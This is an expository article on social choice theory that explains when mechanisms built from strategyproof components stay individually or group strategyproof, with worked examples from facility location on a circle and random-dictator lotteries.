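# Individual and group strategyproofness in mechanisms assembled from simpler ones

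## Individual and group strategyproofness, and four ways to assemble a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that turns the preferences people report into an outcome. Election rules, auctions and the procedures cities use to assign children to schools are all mechanisms. Only the participants, called agents, know their true preferences, and an agent may get a better outcome by reporting false ones. Researchers in social choice theory and mechanism design therefore look for mechanisms that remove the incentive to lie. A mechanism is strategyproof if no single agent can gain by misreporting her preferences. It is group strategyproof if no coalition of agents can gain by misreporting together.

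Every group strategyproof mechanism is strategyproof, since a single agent counts as a coalition. The converse fails, which matters when a designer assembles a mechanism from simpler ones, usually knowing how the components behave and wanting to infer how the composite behaves. That inference can be sound for single agents but unsound for coalitions.

### Definitions

Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, use the standard set-up, with a finite set $N$ of agents and a set $X$ of outcomes. Agent $i$ has a preference $R_i$, a ranking of $X$ that may contain ties. The expression $x\,R_i\,y$ means that $i$ finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, and $x\,P_i\,y$ means that $i$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. A profile $R$ lists one preference for each agent. The domain is the set of preferences that agents may have and report.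 A mechanism $f$ assigns an outcome $f(R)$ to every profile from the domain. Its range is the set of outcomes that it produces for at least one profile, which can be much smaller than $X$.

Agents in this set-up report a whole preference, though a real institution might ask for a bid or a ballot instead. This is without loss of generality if every agent has a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best for her whatever the others do, because the designer can work out that action from her reported preference and take it on her behalf.

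Write $R_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$. The mechanism $f$ is strategyproof if there is no agent $i$, no profile $R$ and no false report $R'_i$ such that

$$f(R'_i, R_{-i})\;P_i\;f(R).$$

Since this must hold for every $R_{-i}$, an agent need not guess what the others will report, or even whether they are honest.

Strategyproofness for coalitions has two versions. A mechanism is weakly group strategyproof if no coalition $S$ has, at any profile $R$, a joint misreport $R'_S$ such that $f(R'_S, R_{-S})\,P_i\,f(R)$ for every member $i$ of $S$. It is strongly group strategyproof if no joint misreport leaves every member at least as well off, $f(R'_S, R_{-S})\,R_i\,f(R)$, and some member strictly better off. The strong version rules out more misreports. From here on, "group strategyproof" means the weak version unless stated otherwise; some authors call this version "coalitional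 strategyproofness".

### The tea rule

A very small example separates individual from group protection. Two agents each like either tea or coffee, and each would like a prize. Agent 1 gets a prize if and only if agent 2 reports liking tea, and agent 2 gets a prize if and only if agent 1 reports liking tea. Neither cares whether the other wins. (Cups of tea and coffee belong to $X$, so that the agents have preferences about them, but the mechanism never serves any: its range consists of the four ways of handing out the prizes.)

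Neither agent's report affects her own prize, so neither can gain by lying alone, and the rule is strategyproof. Suppose both like coffee. Neither wins if they tell the truth, but both win if they both say "tea".

The rule is strategyproof because of its domain. If the domain included agents who care about each other's outcomes, a coffee drinker who wished agent 2 well would have a reason to say "tea" even without a pact. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) restate in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, shows that if agents may have any preferences, a strategyproof mechanism with at least three outcomes in its range must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets her favourite. Work on strategyproofness therefore concentrates on restricted domains. One example is the domain of single-peaked preferences, where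 each agent has a best point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported best points is strategyproof on this domain.

### Why the weak version is usual without money

If we halve the tea rule, agent 1 still gets a prize exactly when agent 2 says "tea", but agent 2 never gets one. An agent 2 who drinks coffee can now lie to get agent 1 a prize without affecting her own outcome, so this half-rule is not strongly group strategyproof. It is weakly group strategyproof, because agent 2 never gains and agent 1 has no influence.

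Whether such favours should count depends largely on whether agents can pay each other. If the prize is worth 100 to agent 1, she can pay agent 2 a fee of 10 for saying "tea", and both gain strictly. Without payments, the favour depends on goodwill. In *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009) write that the weak version is so common in social choice because, without side payments, an agent has no incentive to join a deviation unless she strictly benefits. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023), on matching, defends the weak version on similar grounds, since a strict gain for every member leaves no doubt that each would take part. This defence is reasonable, but it does not cover friends or relatives, who often do each other favours when they lose nothing by it. A designer who expects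 families to apply together may well want the strong version.

If coalition members can pay each other, even the strong version fails to rule out some profitable manipulations. A member who loses 5 will join if another member gains 100 and hands over 10 of it, so what matters is the coalition's total gain. Le Breton and Zaporozhets keep to settings without transfers, where a coalition can only coordinate its reports.

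The two versions are equivalent when all agents share one outcome and no preference contains ties. Any change of outcome then makes each member of a group strictly better or strictly worse off, so a member who does not lose must gain. As Barberà and colleagues point out, the distinction becomes essential with private goods. An agent who cares only about the object she receives is indifferent to how the rest are distributed, so she has many opportunities to help others without hurting herself.

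### Menus

Strategyproofness has an equivalent description that makes the gap easier to see. Hold the reports of everyone but agent $i$ fixed and let her own report vary over the whole domain. The outcomes that result form her menu:

$$M_i(R_{-i}) = \{\,f(R'_i, R_{-i}) : R'_i \text{ in the domain}\,\}.$$

*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) illustrates the idea with a yes-or-no vote. A voter whose vote decides the result has the menu {Yes, No}. Any other voter's menu contains only the result that the other votes have already determined. When each agent receives her own part of the outcome, such as an object, authors often list only that part in her menu. The menu is also called the "option set", "feasible set" or "proper budget set".

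Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategyproof if and only if each agent always receives the best item on her own menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas prove this in a few lines in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022). An agent's menu contains the items she could obtain by some report. If reporting truthfully ever got her less than the best of these, she could do better by lying. Conversely, if reporting truthfully always gets her the best item, no lie can do better, because every lie gets her something on the same menu. In serial dictatorship, for example, agents choose objects in a fixed order, so an agent's menu is whatever the agents before her have left, and her own report has no effect on it.

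An agent cannot change her own menu, but she may change other agents' menus. In the tea rule, agent 1's menu of results for herself has a single item, "prize" or "no prize", and agent 2's report determines which. Basteck and Lojkine also define an agent's menu for others, the set of results she can bring about for other agents by varying her report. Agent 1's menu for agent 2 contains both "prize" and "no prize". Each agent therefore determines the other's result and has no effect on her own. This cannot happen in a nonbossy mechanism, where nobody can change another agent's result without changing her own.

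Coalitions also have menus. Le Breton and Zaporozhets define the menu of a coalition $S$ as the set of outcomes its members can reach by jointly varying their reports while the reports of everyone outside $S$ stay fixed. If the two coffee drinkers start from truthful reports, agent 1 alone can bring about "nobody wins" or "only agent 2 wins", and agent 2 alone can bring about "nobody wins" or "only agent 1 wins". Together they can reach all four outcomes, including "both win", which neither can reach alone.

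This pattern holds for every strategyproof mechanism. If agent $i$ strictly prefers some outcome $y$ to the truthful one, then $y$ is not on her own menu, because the truthful outcome is at least as good for her as anything on that menu. So whenever a joint lie benefits every member of a coalition, the resulting outcome is on the coalition's menu but not on any member's own menu.

### A test with the group of all agents

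The coalition of all agents has the largest menu, the whole range, which gives a quick test. If at some profile every agent prefers another outcome in the range to the truthful outcome, the agents can jointly submit reports that produce it, and the mechanism is not group strategyproof.

Barberà and colleagues give an example that fails the test. Three voters elect any number of candidates from A, B and C, and a candidate needs two votes to win. Voter 1 likes A and B, voter 2 likes B and C, and voter 3 likes A and C. Suppose each voter gains 1 from every elected candidate she likes and loses 3 from every elected candidate she dislikes. If everyone votes honestly, each candidate gets two votes, so all three win and each voter ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If all three voters instead voted for nobody, no candidate would win and each voter would get 0, although no voter could ever gain by lying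 alone.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because even a rule that a single agent can manipulate may pass. Choosing the mean of the reported best points on a line, for example, is efficient, but with best points at 0, 3 and 9 the mean is 4, and the middle agent can move it to exactly 3 by reporting 0. A strategyproof rule can also pass the test while a coalition smaller than the full group can still manipulate it. Suppose the tea rule has a third agent who collects every prize that the first two fail to win. Every outcome now hands out two prizes, so none is better for all three agents than another, but two coffee drinkers still profit by both saying "tea". To establish group strategyproofness, one has to run the test on every coalition's menu, for every set of reports by the agents outside that coalition.

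Ties weaken the test further, since it detects only outcomes that are strictly better for everybody. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) studies single-peaked agents mixed with agents who are indifferent among all outcomes. When there are no indifferent agents, every strategyproof rule whose range is the whole set of outcomes is group strategyproof, but when there are some, even a weakly group strategyproof rule may be inefficient in the ordinary sense that somebody could gain without anybody else losing. For example, suppose agent 1 chooses between $x$ and $y$, and the rule selects $x$ when she is indifferent. If she is indifferent and agent 2 prefers $y$, then $x$ is inefficient, because $y$ would help agent 2 without hurting agent 1. But no coalition can profit strictly, because agent 2 has no influence and an indifferent agent 1 has nothing to gain.

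### Whether a coalition holds together

As Le Breton and Zaporozhets put it in game-theoretic terms, group strategyproofness requires honest reporting to be a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no coalition can deviate to the benefit of all its members. A mechanism fails this condition if any coalition has a profitable joint lie, even one that its members would not stick to.

Such a betrayal can occur if the tea rule is changed so that the mechanism also serves each agent the drink she reports. Suppose a favourite drink is worth 1, the other drink 0 and a prize 10. Honesty is still always best for a single agent, since her report decides only her own drink. Two honest coffee drinkers get 1 each, but if both say "tea" they get 10 each. An agent who expects the other to keep this pact can get 11 by saying "coffee" instead, which leaves her partner with 0. The coalition therefore faces a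 prisoner's dilemma, and its pact is unlikely to hold without some means of enforcement. Under the original rule, nobody gains by breaking the pact.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, built a solution concept on this objection. Players who can talk but cannot make binding commitments will make only self-enforcing agreements, and an equilibrium is "coalition-proof" roughly when no self-enforcing deviation upsets it. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, extended the idea to players who correlate their strategies through conversation. Moreno, Berga and Barberà, in *Immunity to Credible Deviations from the Truth*, study a property of mechanisms that lies between individual and group strategyproofness. They count a joint lie as credible only if no member would gain by changing only her own report.

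These refinements do not always agree. In the election above, suppose the three voters have agreed to vote for nobody. No voter can change the outcome alone, because one vote elects no one, so the pact is credible in the sense of Moreno and colleagues. But voters 1 and 2 both like B, and if they both voted for B, they would each get 1 instead of 0. The pact therefore fails under a definition that lets smaller groups break away. The refinements also disagree about whole classes of rules. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, proved that generalized median rules for several issues are coalition-proof, while Barberà and colleagues report that many rules of this kind are open to credible manipulation.

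One good reason to keep group strategyproofness as the benchmark is that a mechanism that satisfies it also resists coalitions under every milder definition, so there is no need to choose among them. Where individual and group strategyproofness coincide, every definition between them coincides too, and the dispute about credibility doesn't matter. A failure of group strategyproofness is harder to interpret. Le Breton and Zaporozhets advise caution with negative verdicts, and the sensible next step is to ask whether the agents would stick to the particular lie, or whether they have a way to commit themselves.

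### Four ways of assembling

A switching mechanism uses the reports to determine which component to apply. A lottery draws the component at random, as in the random dictator rule, which draws one agent and picks her favourite outcome. Components run side by side when each settles its own part of the outcome, as when a committee votes on several issues separately. They run in sequence when a later component starts from the result of an earlier one, as when a group wins an auction and then divides the bill among its members.

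The tea rule combines two component rules side by side, one awarding agent 1's prize and the other agent 2's. Each component is weakly group strategyproof because an agent who lies to help the other gains nothing. In the combined rule, the two agents can lie to help each other and both gain, so it is no longer weakly group strategyproof, though it is still individually strategyproof. Neither component is strongly group strategyproof, so checking them for that property would have given a designer some warning.

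A mechanism assembled from strategyproof parts can also fail to be individually strategyproof. *When Bidders Are DAOs* (2023) studies online organisations whose members pool money to bid as a group. It combines a strategyproof auction among the groups with a strategyproof rule for sharing costs inside each group, and constructs a case in which, however the group forms its bid from the members' reports, some member can profit by lying. Alon and colleagues place a facility on a circle by switching between two strategyproof mechanisms, depending on whether all the agents are on one semicircle. The combination is strategyproof, which they call "quite extraordinary", but it is not group strategyproof.

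## Switching between mechanisms according to the reports

When the reports determine which component applies, a single agent can often manipulate the composite even if every component is group strategyproof. Suppose a village on a straight road is placing a bus stop, and each agent wants it as close to her home as possible. Putting the stop at the leftmost reported home is group strategyproof, and so is putting it at the rightmost. Suppose the composite uses the leftmost report if the reports span a distance of at most 1, and the rightmost report otherwise. If two agents live at 0 and 0.9, honest reports put the stop at 0, which is 0.9 away from the second agent. If she reports 1.1 instead, the span exceeds 1, the stop moves to 1.1, and her distance falls to 0.2.

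When agent 1 reports 0, agent 2's menu consists of the outcomes from −1 to 0, which she can reach through the leftmost rule, and 0 and all outcomes above 1, which she can reach through the rightmost rule. If she reports honestly, she gets the best outcome available through the leftmost rule, but she can get a better one through the rightmost rule by misreporting. Changing the threshold from 1 to some other number $s$ does not help, because an agent who lives between $s/2$ and $s$ then has the same incentive to misreport.

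If each component is strategyproof, no agent can gain by a lie that leaves the same component in use, but an agent may gain by a lie that triggers a different one. If the switch depends on only one agent's report, everyone else faces a fixed strategyproof rule, so the designer has to check only that agent. Alon and colleagues remark that hybrids in which every agent can trigger the switch are usually not strategyproof. Their circle mechanism is an exception, but it is not group strategyproof, and the coalitions that manipulate it do so without changing which component is used.

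### A facility on a circle

The circle has circumference 1, and an agent's cost is her distance to the facility along the circle. The circle could represent a ring-shaped computer network or the possible times for a daily task, since 23:59 is as close to 00:01 as it is to 23:57. The designer wants a low maximum cost, which is the distance from the facility to the farthest agent, as one might when siting a fire station. A mechanism's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its maximum cost can exceed the lowest possible maximum cost.

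Schummer and Vohra (2002) proved that, on a circle, every deterministic strategyproof mechanism whose range is the whole circle is a dictatorship. A dictatorship has a ratio of 2, since no agent's distance from the dictator exceeds twice the lowest possible maximum cost. In *Strategyproof Approximation of the Minimax on Networks* (2010), Alon, Feldman and colleagues therefore turn to randomized mechanisms, under which agents compare expected distances.

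Their first component is a mechanism for agents on a line, where the midpoint between the two outermost reports minimises the maximum cost. Choosing the midpoint is easy to manipulate, though. If the agents are at 0 and 1, the second can report 2 and move the midpoint to her own location. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, remove this incentive with a lottery that Alon and colleagues call Left-Right-Middle. It selects the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost report with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the agent at 1 exaggerates by $\delta$, the midpoint moves $\delta/2$ towards her and the right end moves $\delta$ away from her. The midpoint is twice as likely to be selected as the right end, so the two effects cancel.

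If the outermost agents are a distance $L$ apart, the midpoint has a maximum cost of $L/2$ and either end has a maximum cost of $L$. The lottery therefore averages $3L/4$, which gives a ratio of 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof mechanism does better. If two agents live at 0 and 1, their expected distances from the facility add up to at least 1 under any lottery, so one of them, say the agent at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If she lived at 2 instead, the facility's expected distance from the point 1 would still have to be at least 1/2, because otherwise an agent living at 1 would gain by reporting 2. The best location would then be 1, with a maximum cost of 1, and every unit of distance from it would add a unit to the maximum cost, so the expected maximum cost would be at least 3/2. A very short arc of a circle behaves like a line, so the bound applies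 to circles too.

On a circle, Left-Right-Middle makes sense only if all the reports fit on one semicircle, which the mechanism can treat as an interval. Otherwise there is no leftmost or rightmost report, and the hybrid switches to a second component, Random Center. It works as follows:

1. Mark the point directly opposite each report. The marks divide the circle into arcs.
2. Draw one arc, with a probability equal to its length.
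3. Put the facility at the midpoint of that arc.

An agent's distance to the facility is 1/2 minus the distance from the facility to her mark. The worst-off agent is therefore the one whose mark is nearest to the facility, so the best location is the midpoint of the longest arc.

Take agents at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Their marks are at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, which gives arcs of length 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 with midpoints at 0.35, 0.7 and 0.05. The expected cost of the agent at 0 is

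$$0.3 \times 0.35 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.24.$$

The agent at 0.4 also has an expected cost of 0.24, and the agent at 0.7 has one of 0.21.

Random Center has a ratio of at most 3/2 as well. If the longest arc has length $\ell$, the lowest possible maximum cost is $(1-\ell)/2$. The mechanism achieves it with probability at least $\ell$, and otherwise the maximum cost is at most 1/2. The ratio is therefore at most $1+\ell$, which is below 3/2 because $\ell$ is below 1/2 whenever the reports do not fit on a semicircle. The hybrid therefore has a ratio of 3/2, the lowest possible for any strategyproof mechanism.

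This optimality applies only to the maximum cost. Meir (2019), in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle*, points out that the hybrid does badly on total cost. If $n-1$ agents share one location and the last agent is elsewhere, Left-Right-Middle has an expected total cost $n/2$ times the minimum, whereas choosing the location of an agent drawn at random has an expected total cost of at most twice the minimum.

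### Why no single agent can gain

Alon and colleagues prove strategyproofness by examining four kinds of lie, grouped by which component applies before and after the lie. Two facts about the components shorten the proof.

Under Left-Right-Middle, an agent's expected cost is at least half her distance to any reported location. Let $L$ be the length of the reported arc, $p$ any report on it, and $d$ the agent's distance to $p$. Her distances to the two ends add up to at least $L$, and each end has probability 1/4, so the ends contribute at least $L/4$ to her expected cost. The midpoint is at most $L/2$ from $p$, so it is at least $d-L/2$ from the agent. It has probability 1/2, so it contributes at least $d/2-L/4$. The sum is at least $d/2$. For an agent who lives on the reported arc, the expected cost is exactly half her distance to the further end.

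The other fact is a formula for Random Center, which follows from Alon and colleagues' lemmas. Compare the mechanism with a facility placed uniformly at random, which costs every agent 1/4 on average. Random Center concentrates the probability of each arc at its midpoint. For an agent at $y$, this makes no difference on an arc along which the distance from $y$ steadily rises or falls, because the average distance over such an arc equals the distance to its midpoint. The exceptions are the arc that contains $y$ and the arc that contains the opposite point $\hat y$. If the ends of the arc around $y$ are at distances $a \le b$ from $y$, a uniform draw contributes $(a^2+b^2)/2$ to the expected cost, and the midpoint contributes $(b^2-a^2)/2$. The agent saves $a^2$. The same calculation around $\hat y$ gives a loss instead of a saving. Writing $m(y)$ for the distance from $y$ to the nearest mark,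 the expected cost is

$$c(y) = \tfrac14 - m(y)^2 + m(\hat y)^2.$$

An honest agent has her own mark directly opposite her, so the last term is zero and her cost is $1/4 - m(y)^2$. In the example, the mark nearest to the agent at 0 is the one at 0.9, so her cost is $0.25 - 0.1^2 = 0.24$, as before. An agent therefore does best when all the marks are far from her, which happens when nobody reports a location nearly opposite her own.

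Suppose one agent lies, and let $D$ be her distance to the furthest of the other agents. The furthest agent's report doesn't change, so its mark stays at distance $m = 1/2 - D$ from the liar.

If Left-Right-Middle applies both before and after the lie, her cost is $D/2$ when she is honest, and when she lies it is still at least half her distance to that unchanged report. This argument also covers a case that does not arise on a line, where an agent at one end reports a location so far beyond the other end that the shortest route from her true location to her false one runs round the back of the circle. Alon and colleagues treat that case separately.

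If the lie replaces Left-Right-Middle with Random Center, her honest cost of $D/2$ equals $1/4 - m/2$. After the lie, there is a mark no further than $m$ from her, so her cost is at least $1/4 - m^2$. Since $m$ is at most $1/2$, $m^2$ is at most $m/2$, and she does not gain.

If Random Center applies both before and after she lies, the lie can hurt her in two ways. It moves her own mark away from the point opposite her, which can make the last term of the formula positive, and it may bring that mark closer to her than any other mark. It cannot move any other mark away from her. A single liar therefore cannot gain.

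The remaining lie replaces Random Center with Left-Right-Middle. Her honest cost is at most 1/4. Let $M$ be the midpoint of the reported arc after the lie. Everyone else is within 1/4 of $M$, so she must be at least 1/4 from it, or the honest reports would have fitted on a semicircle. Her distances to the two ends of the reported arc add up either to twice her distance to $M$ or to the length of the rest of the circle, and both are at least 1/2. Her expected cost is therefore at least

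$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac14.$$

So no single agent can profit from any of the four kinds of lie. The proof depends on the combination of these two components, because an honest agent's cost under Left-Right-Middle is at most 1/4, and the cost to an agent who has to lie to trigger it is at least 1/4.

### How two agents defeat Random Center

An agent can move only her own mark, but that mark may be the one hurting another agent. In the example, the agents at 0 and 0.4 are nearly opposite each other, and the mark nearest to each is the other's, at a distance of 0.1. If the agent at 0.4 reports 0.35, her mark moves from 0.9 to 0.85, which is 0.15 from the agent at 0.

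Suppose each of two such agents shifts her report by $e$ towards the other, and no third mark is nearer to either of them than $m+e$. By the formula, each agent's own shift costs her $e^2$, and her partner's shift saves her $(m+e)^2 - m^2 = 2me + e^2$. Each ends up better off by $2me$. For a small shift, the price of the favour is much smaller than its value. In the example, if the two agents report 0.05 and 0.35, both their costs fall from 0.24 to

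$$0.25 - 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.23.$$

The third agent, who told the truth, pays for part of this: her cost rises from 0.21 to 0.2275.

In 2009 Alon and colleagues credited Dror Shemesh with a counterexample but did not print it. The 2010 journal version credits Shemesh and Omri Sivan and gives the numbers. The agents are at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.75, and the first two report 0.1 and 0.45. Their costs fall from 0.2475 to 0.2425, the gain of $2me$ with $m = e = 0.05$.

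As in the tea rule, the agents exchange favours, but here doing a favour raises an agent's own cost, so each has a reason to break the agreement. If the first agent goes back to reporting 0 while the second keeps reporting 0.35, the first agent's cost drops further, from 0.23 to 0.2275, and the second agent's rises to 0.2425, which is more than if both had been honest. They face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the version of the tea rule that also serves drinks, so their joint lie is a danger mainly when they can commit to it, for instance because one company operates both of the computers that report their locations.

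### The switch is safe against coalitions

In both numerical examples, Random Center applies before and after the lie. Although a coalition can cause a switch more easily than one agent can, the other three kinds of lie never benefit every member of a coalition. Alon and colleagues do not prove this, but it follows from the same two facts.

In the first case, the honest reports fit on one semicircle, with ends $A$ and $B$ a distance $L$ apart. An agent at either end has a cost of $L/2$ when everyone reports honestly. If the coalition has a member at each end, these two members' distances to the facility add up to at least $L$ wherever it is placed, so they cannot both get below $L/2$, whichever component the coalition's lies trigger.

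If the coalition does not have members at both ends, all the agents at one end, say $A$, are honest. For any member who lives at least as far from $A$ as from $B$, the furthest report is at $A$. That report has not moved, so the argument for a single liar applies to her and she does not gain. If there is no such member, everyone in the coalition lives closer to $A$ than to $B$. Then the agents at $B$ are honest too, and the same argument works with $B$ in place of $A$.

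Suppose instead that the honest reports do not fit on a semicircle, but the coalition's false reports make them fit. With honest reports, every agent's cost was at most 1/4. An agent who lives at least 1/4 from the midpoint $M$ of the reported arc now has a cost of at least 1/4, so if every member of the coalition gains, every member lives less than 1/4 from $M$. The agents outside the coalition reported honestly, so they live on the reported arc and are therefore within 1/4 of $M$. All the agents then live on one semicircle, which contradicts the assumption.

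The weakness of the hybrid thus lies entirely within Random Center, and a designer can remove it by replacing that component. Alon and colleagues consider a cruder hybrid on the way to their own, which also uses Left-Right-Middle on a semicircle but otherwise places the facility uniformly at random on the circle. They prove only that this hybrid is individually strategyproof. It is in fact group strategyproof:

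- A coalition that keeps the random point in use changes nothing, because its members' reports have no influence on where the point falls.
- A coalition that triggers the random point gives each member an expected cost of 1/4, and no honest agent pays more than that under Left-Right-Middle.
- A coalition that moves from the random point to Left-Right-Middle fails for the reason just given, since that argument used only the fact that honest costs were at most 1/4.
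- A coalition that stays within Left-Right-Middle fails by the argument about the two ends.

The guarantee is only weak group strategyproofness. With agents at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the outer two can report 0.05 and 0.15. Their own expected costs stay at 0.1, but the middle agent's falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The outer agents can therefore help her without raising their own expected costs, which strong group strategyproofness forbids.

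The cruder hybrid also has a higher ratio, 7/4. In the worst case, many agents are spread evenly over slightly more than a semicircle. The best location is the middle of that stretch, with a maximum cost of about 1/4. A random point falls outside the stretch about half the time, and then some agent is almost 1/2 away. When it falls inside, the maximum cost averages about 3/8. The overall average is about 7/16, or 7/4 times the optimum.

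Using Random Center with some probability and the uniform draw otherwise would give a lower ratio, but two nearly opposite agents could again gain by misreporting. Under the uniform draw, every agent's expected distance from the facility is 1/4 whatever the reports are, so including it reduces those gains but doesn't eliminate them.

### Can a group strategyproof mechanism reach 3/2?

Alon and colleagues asked in 2009, and again in 2010, whether any group strategyproof mechanism on a circle has a ratio of 3/2. The question appears to be still open. The cruder hybrid shows that the best possible ratio is at most 7/4, and it is at least 3/2 because even individually strategyproof mechanisms cannot do better. The best strategyproof mechanism for total cost on a circle is also unknown, according to *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* (2025).

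*Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (Gomes, Klumper and colleagues, 2026) solves a closely related problem, in which the agents are still on a circle but the facility can go anywhere in the plane, with distances measured in a straight line. One example is an offshore wind platform that serves towns along a curved coast. The paper's Chord-Midpoint Mechanism is group strategyproof and has a ratio of 3/2.

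This mechanism also switches according to whether the agents fit on a semicircle. Take a circle of radius 1. If the shortest arc containing all the reports spans 180 degrees or more, the facility goes to the centre of the circle, which is at a distance of 1 from everyone and is the best possible location. If the arc spans a smaller angle $\alpha$, let $A$ and $B$ be its two ends. The facility goes to $A$ and to $B$ with probability

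$$\lambda(\alpha) = \frac{\cos(\alpha/2)}{2\,(1+\cos(\alpha/2))}$$

each, and otherwise to the midpoint of the straight line between them. For very small angles, $\lambda$ is close to 1/4, so the lottery is almost the same as Left-Right-Middle. At 120 degrees each end has a probability of 1/6. As the angle approaches 180 degrees, the probability of the ends falls to zero and the midpoint of the line approaches the centre of the circle.

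The two components therefore agree at the boundary between them, so a small change in the reports never causes a large change in anyone's expected cost. The ratio of the Chord-Midpoint Mechanism also changes smoothly, from 3/2 for very small angles to 4/3 at 120 degrees and 1 at 180. The hybrid for the circle is discontinuous. With agents at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, it uses Left-Right-Middle, and the middle agent's expected cost is 0.125. If the last agent moves slightly past 0.5, the hybrid switches to Random Center and the middle agent's expected cost jumps to almost 0.19.

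The proof of group strategyproofness again starts from the agents at the two ends. When everyone reports honestly, each has an expected cost of half the distance between $A$ and $B$. Wherever the facility goes, their distances to it add up to at least the distance between $A$ and $B$, so if both belong to the coalition, they cannot both gain. If at least one of them is not in the coalition, Gomes and colleagues split the joint lie into two steps. First, only the members who live between the ends change their reports. This either leaves the arc unchanged or widens it, and widening it raises the cost of everyone on the original arc. Then, if an agent at one end belongs to the coalition, she changes her own report, and individual strategyproofness guarantees that this step does not help her.

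The mechanism is strongly group strategyproof too. On a line or along an arc, two outer agents can move their reports inwards by equal amounts and help someone between them without losing anything themselves, because the new reports are still on the shortest path between their homes. In the plane, the shortest path between $A$ and $B$ is a straight line that meets the circle only at those two points. Any lie that changes the arc puts some probability on a location off that line, which strictly increases the sum of the two agents' expected costs, so at least one of them loses.

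This result requires randomness, since Gomes and colleagues also prove that every deterministic group strategyproof mechanism in the same setting has a ratio of at least 2. It also requires the agents to be on a circle. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, study agents who may live anywhere in a space such as the plane. They adapt Left-Right-Middle by applying it to the locations of two agents chosen in advance. The resulting mechanism is group strategyproof, with a ratio of 3/2 for two agents and 2 for three or more.

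The success in the plane does not carry over to the original problem, because the mechanism relies on placing the facility at the centre of the circle. The centre is equally far from every agent whatever the reports are, so a coalition cannot gain by misreporting to make the mechanism choose it, and it is the best location whenever the mechanism does choose it. When the facility has to be on the circle, a uniformly random point also gives every agent the same expected distance, but it can be far from optimal. Random Center comes closer to the optimum by making the lottery depend on the reports, but two nearly opposite agents can exploit that dependence.

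## Choosing between mechanisms by lottery

The hybrids for the circle needed a long proof of individual strategyproofness because one agent's report could change which component applied. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing the component at random, with probabilities fixed before anyone reports. Suppose the lottery selects component $f_k$ with probability $p_k$, and agent $i$ judges lotteries by her expected utility. If she reports honestly, she gets

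$$\sum_k p_k\,u_i(f_k(R)).$$

If every component is strategyproof, she maximises each term of this sum by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, so she also maximises the sum. The lottery is therefore strategyproof, however different its components are. The simplest example is random dictator, which gives each agent the same chance of deciding the outcome.

A lottery between mechanisms can retain some protection against manipulation even if one of them is manipulable. In *Partially Strategyproof Mechanisms for the Assignment Problem*, Mennle and Seuken (2014) mix a strategyproof rule for assigning objects with a more efficient rule that agents can manipulate. A lie that helps an agent under the second rule hurts her under the first. If the second rule is chosen with a small enough probability, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain for every agent who is not close to indifferent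 between two objects.

A strategyproof lottery need not consist of strategyproof parts. Left-Right-Middle, for example, includes the manipulable midpoint rule. It is strategyproof only because an agent's cost is proportional to her distance from the chosen point. If agents at 0 and 1 had costs equal to the square of the distance, the agent at 1 could report 1.2 and lower her expected cost from 0.375 to 0.34. Peters, Roy and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic strategy-proof rules over single-peaked domains*, show that any lottery that depends only on the reported best points and is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences is a mixture of strategyproof deterministic rules.

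### Compromises before the draw

Two friends choose a restaurant by random dictator. The first values Thai food at 10, Italian at 8 and Greek at 0. The second values Greek at 10, Italian at 8 and Thai at 0. If both are honest, each has an expected utility of 5. If both say "Italian", each gets 8 for certain.

Once the friends know who the dictator is, no coalition can gain, since the dictator already gets her favourite and the other friend has no influence. Before the draw, each friend can give up 2 if she becomes the dictator in return for 8 if she does not.

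If the components are group strategyproof, then in each draw at least one member of a lying coalition fails to gain. But this may be a different member in each draw, so every member may gain on average. This cannot happen with a coalition of one, which is why the argument for single agents does not extend to groups.

The designer can therefore restore group strategyproofness by holding the draw in public before the friends report. Honest agents face the same chances as before. This works only if the friends cannot sign a binding agreement before the draw, because such an agreement would again give each of them 8.

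Without restrictions on preferences, compromises of this kind leave very few group strategyproof lotteries. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategyproof lottery over alternatives is a mixture of "unilateral" schemes, in which only one agent affects the outcome, and "duple" schemes, which can select only two alternatives. If a lottery always selects an alternative that everyone ranks first whenever one exists, each scheme in the mixture must do so too. With three or more alternatives, a duple scheme cannot, because the common favourite may be one it never selects. A unilateral scheme can do so only by always picking its one agent's favourite. The lottery must therefore be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal probabilities.

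Barberà studied the corresponding question for coalitions in *A Note on Group Strategy-Proof Decision Schemes* (1979). The restaurant example answers it for lotteries that respect unanimity. Two agents who each have a chance of being the dictator may have opposite favourites but both value a compromise almost as highly. Both then gain by naming the compromise. To be group strategyproof, a lottery that respects unanimity must therefore give one agent all the probability, which makes it an ordinary dictatorship.

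### Random dictator on a network

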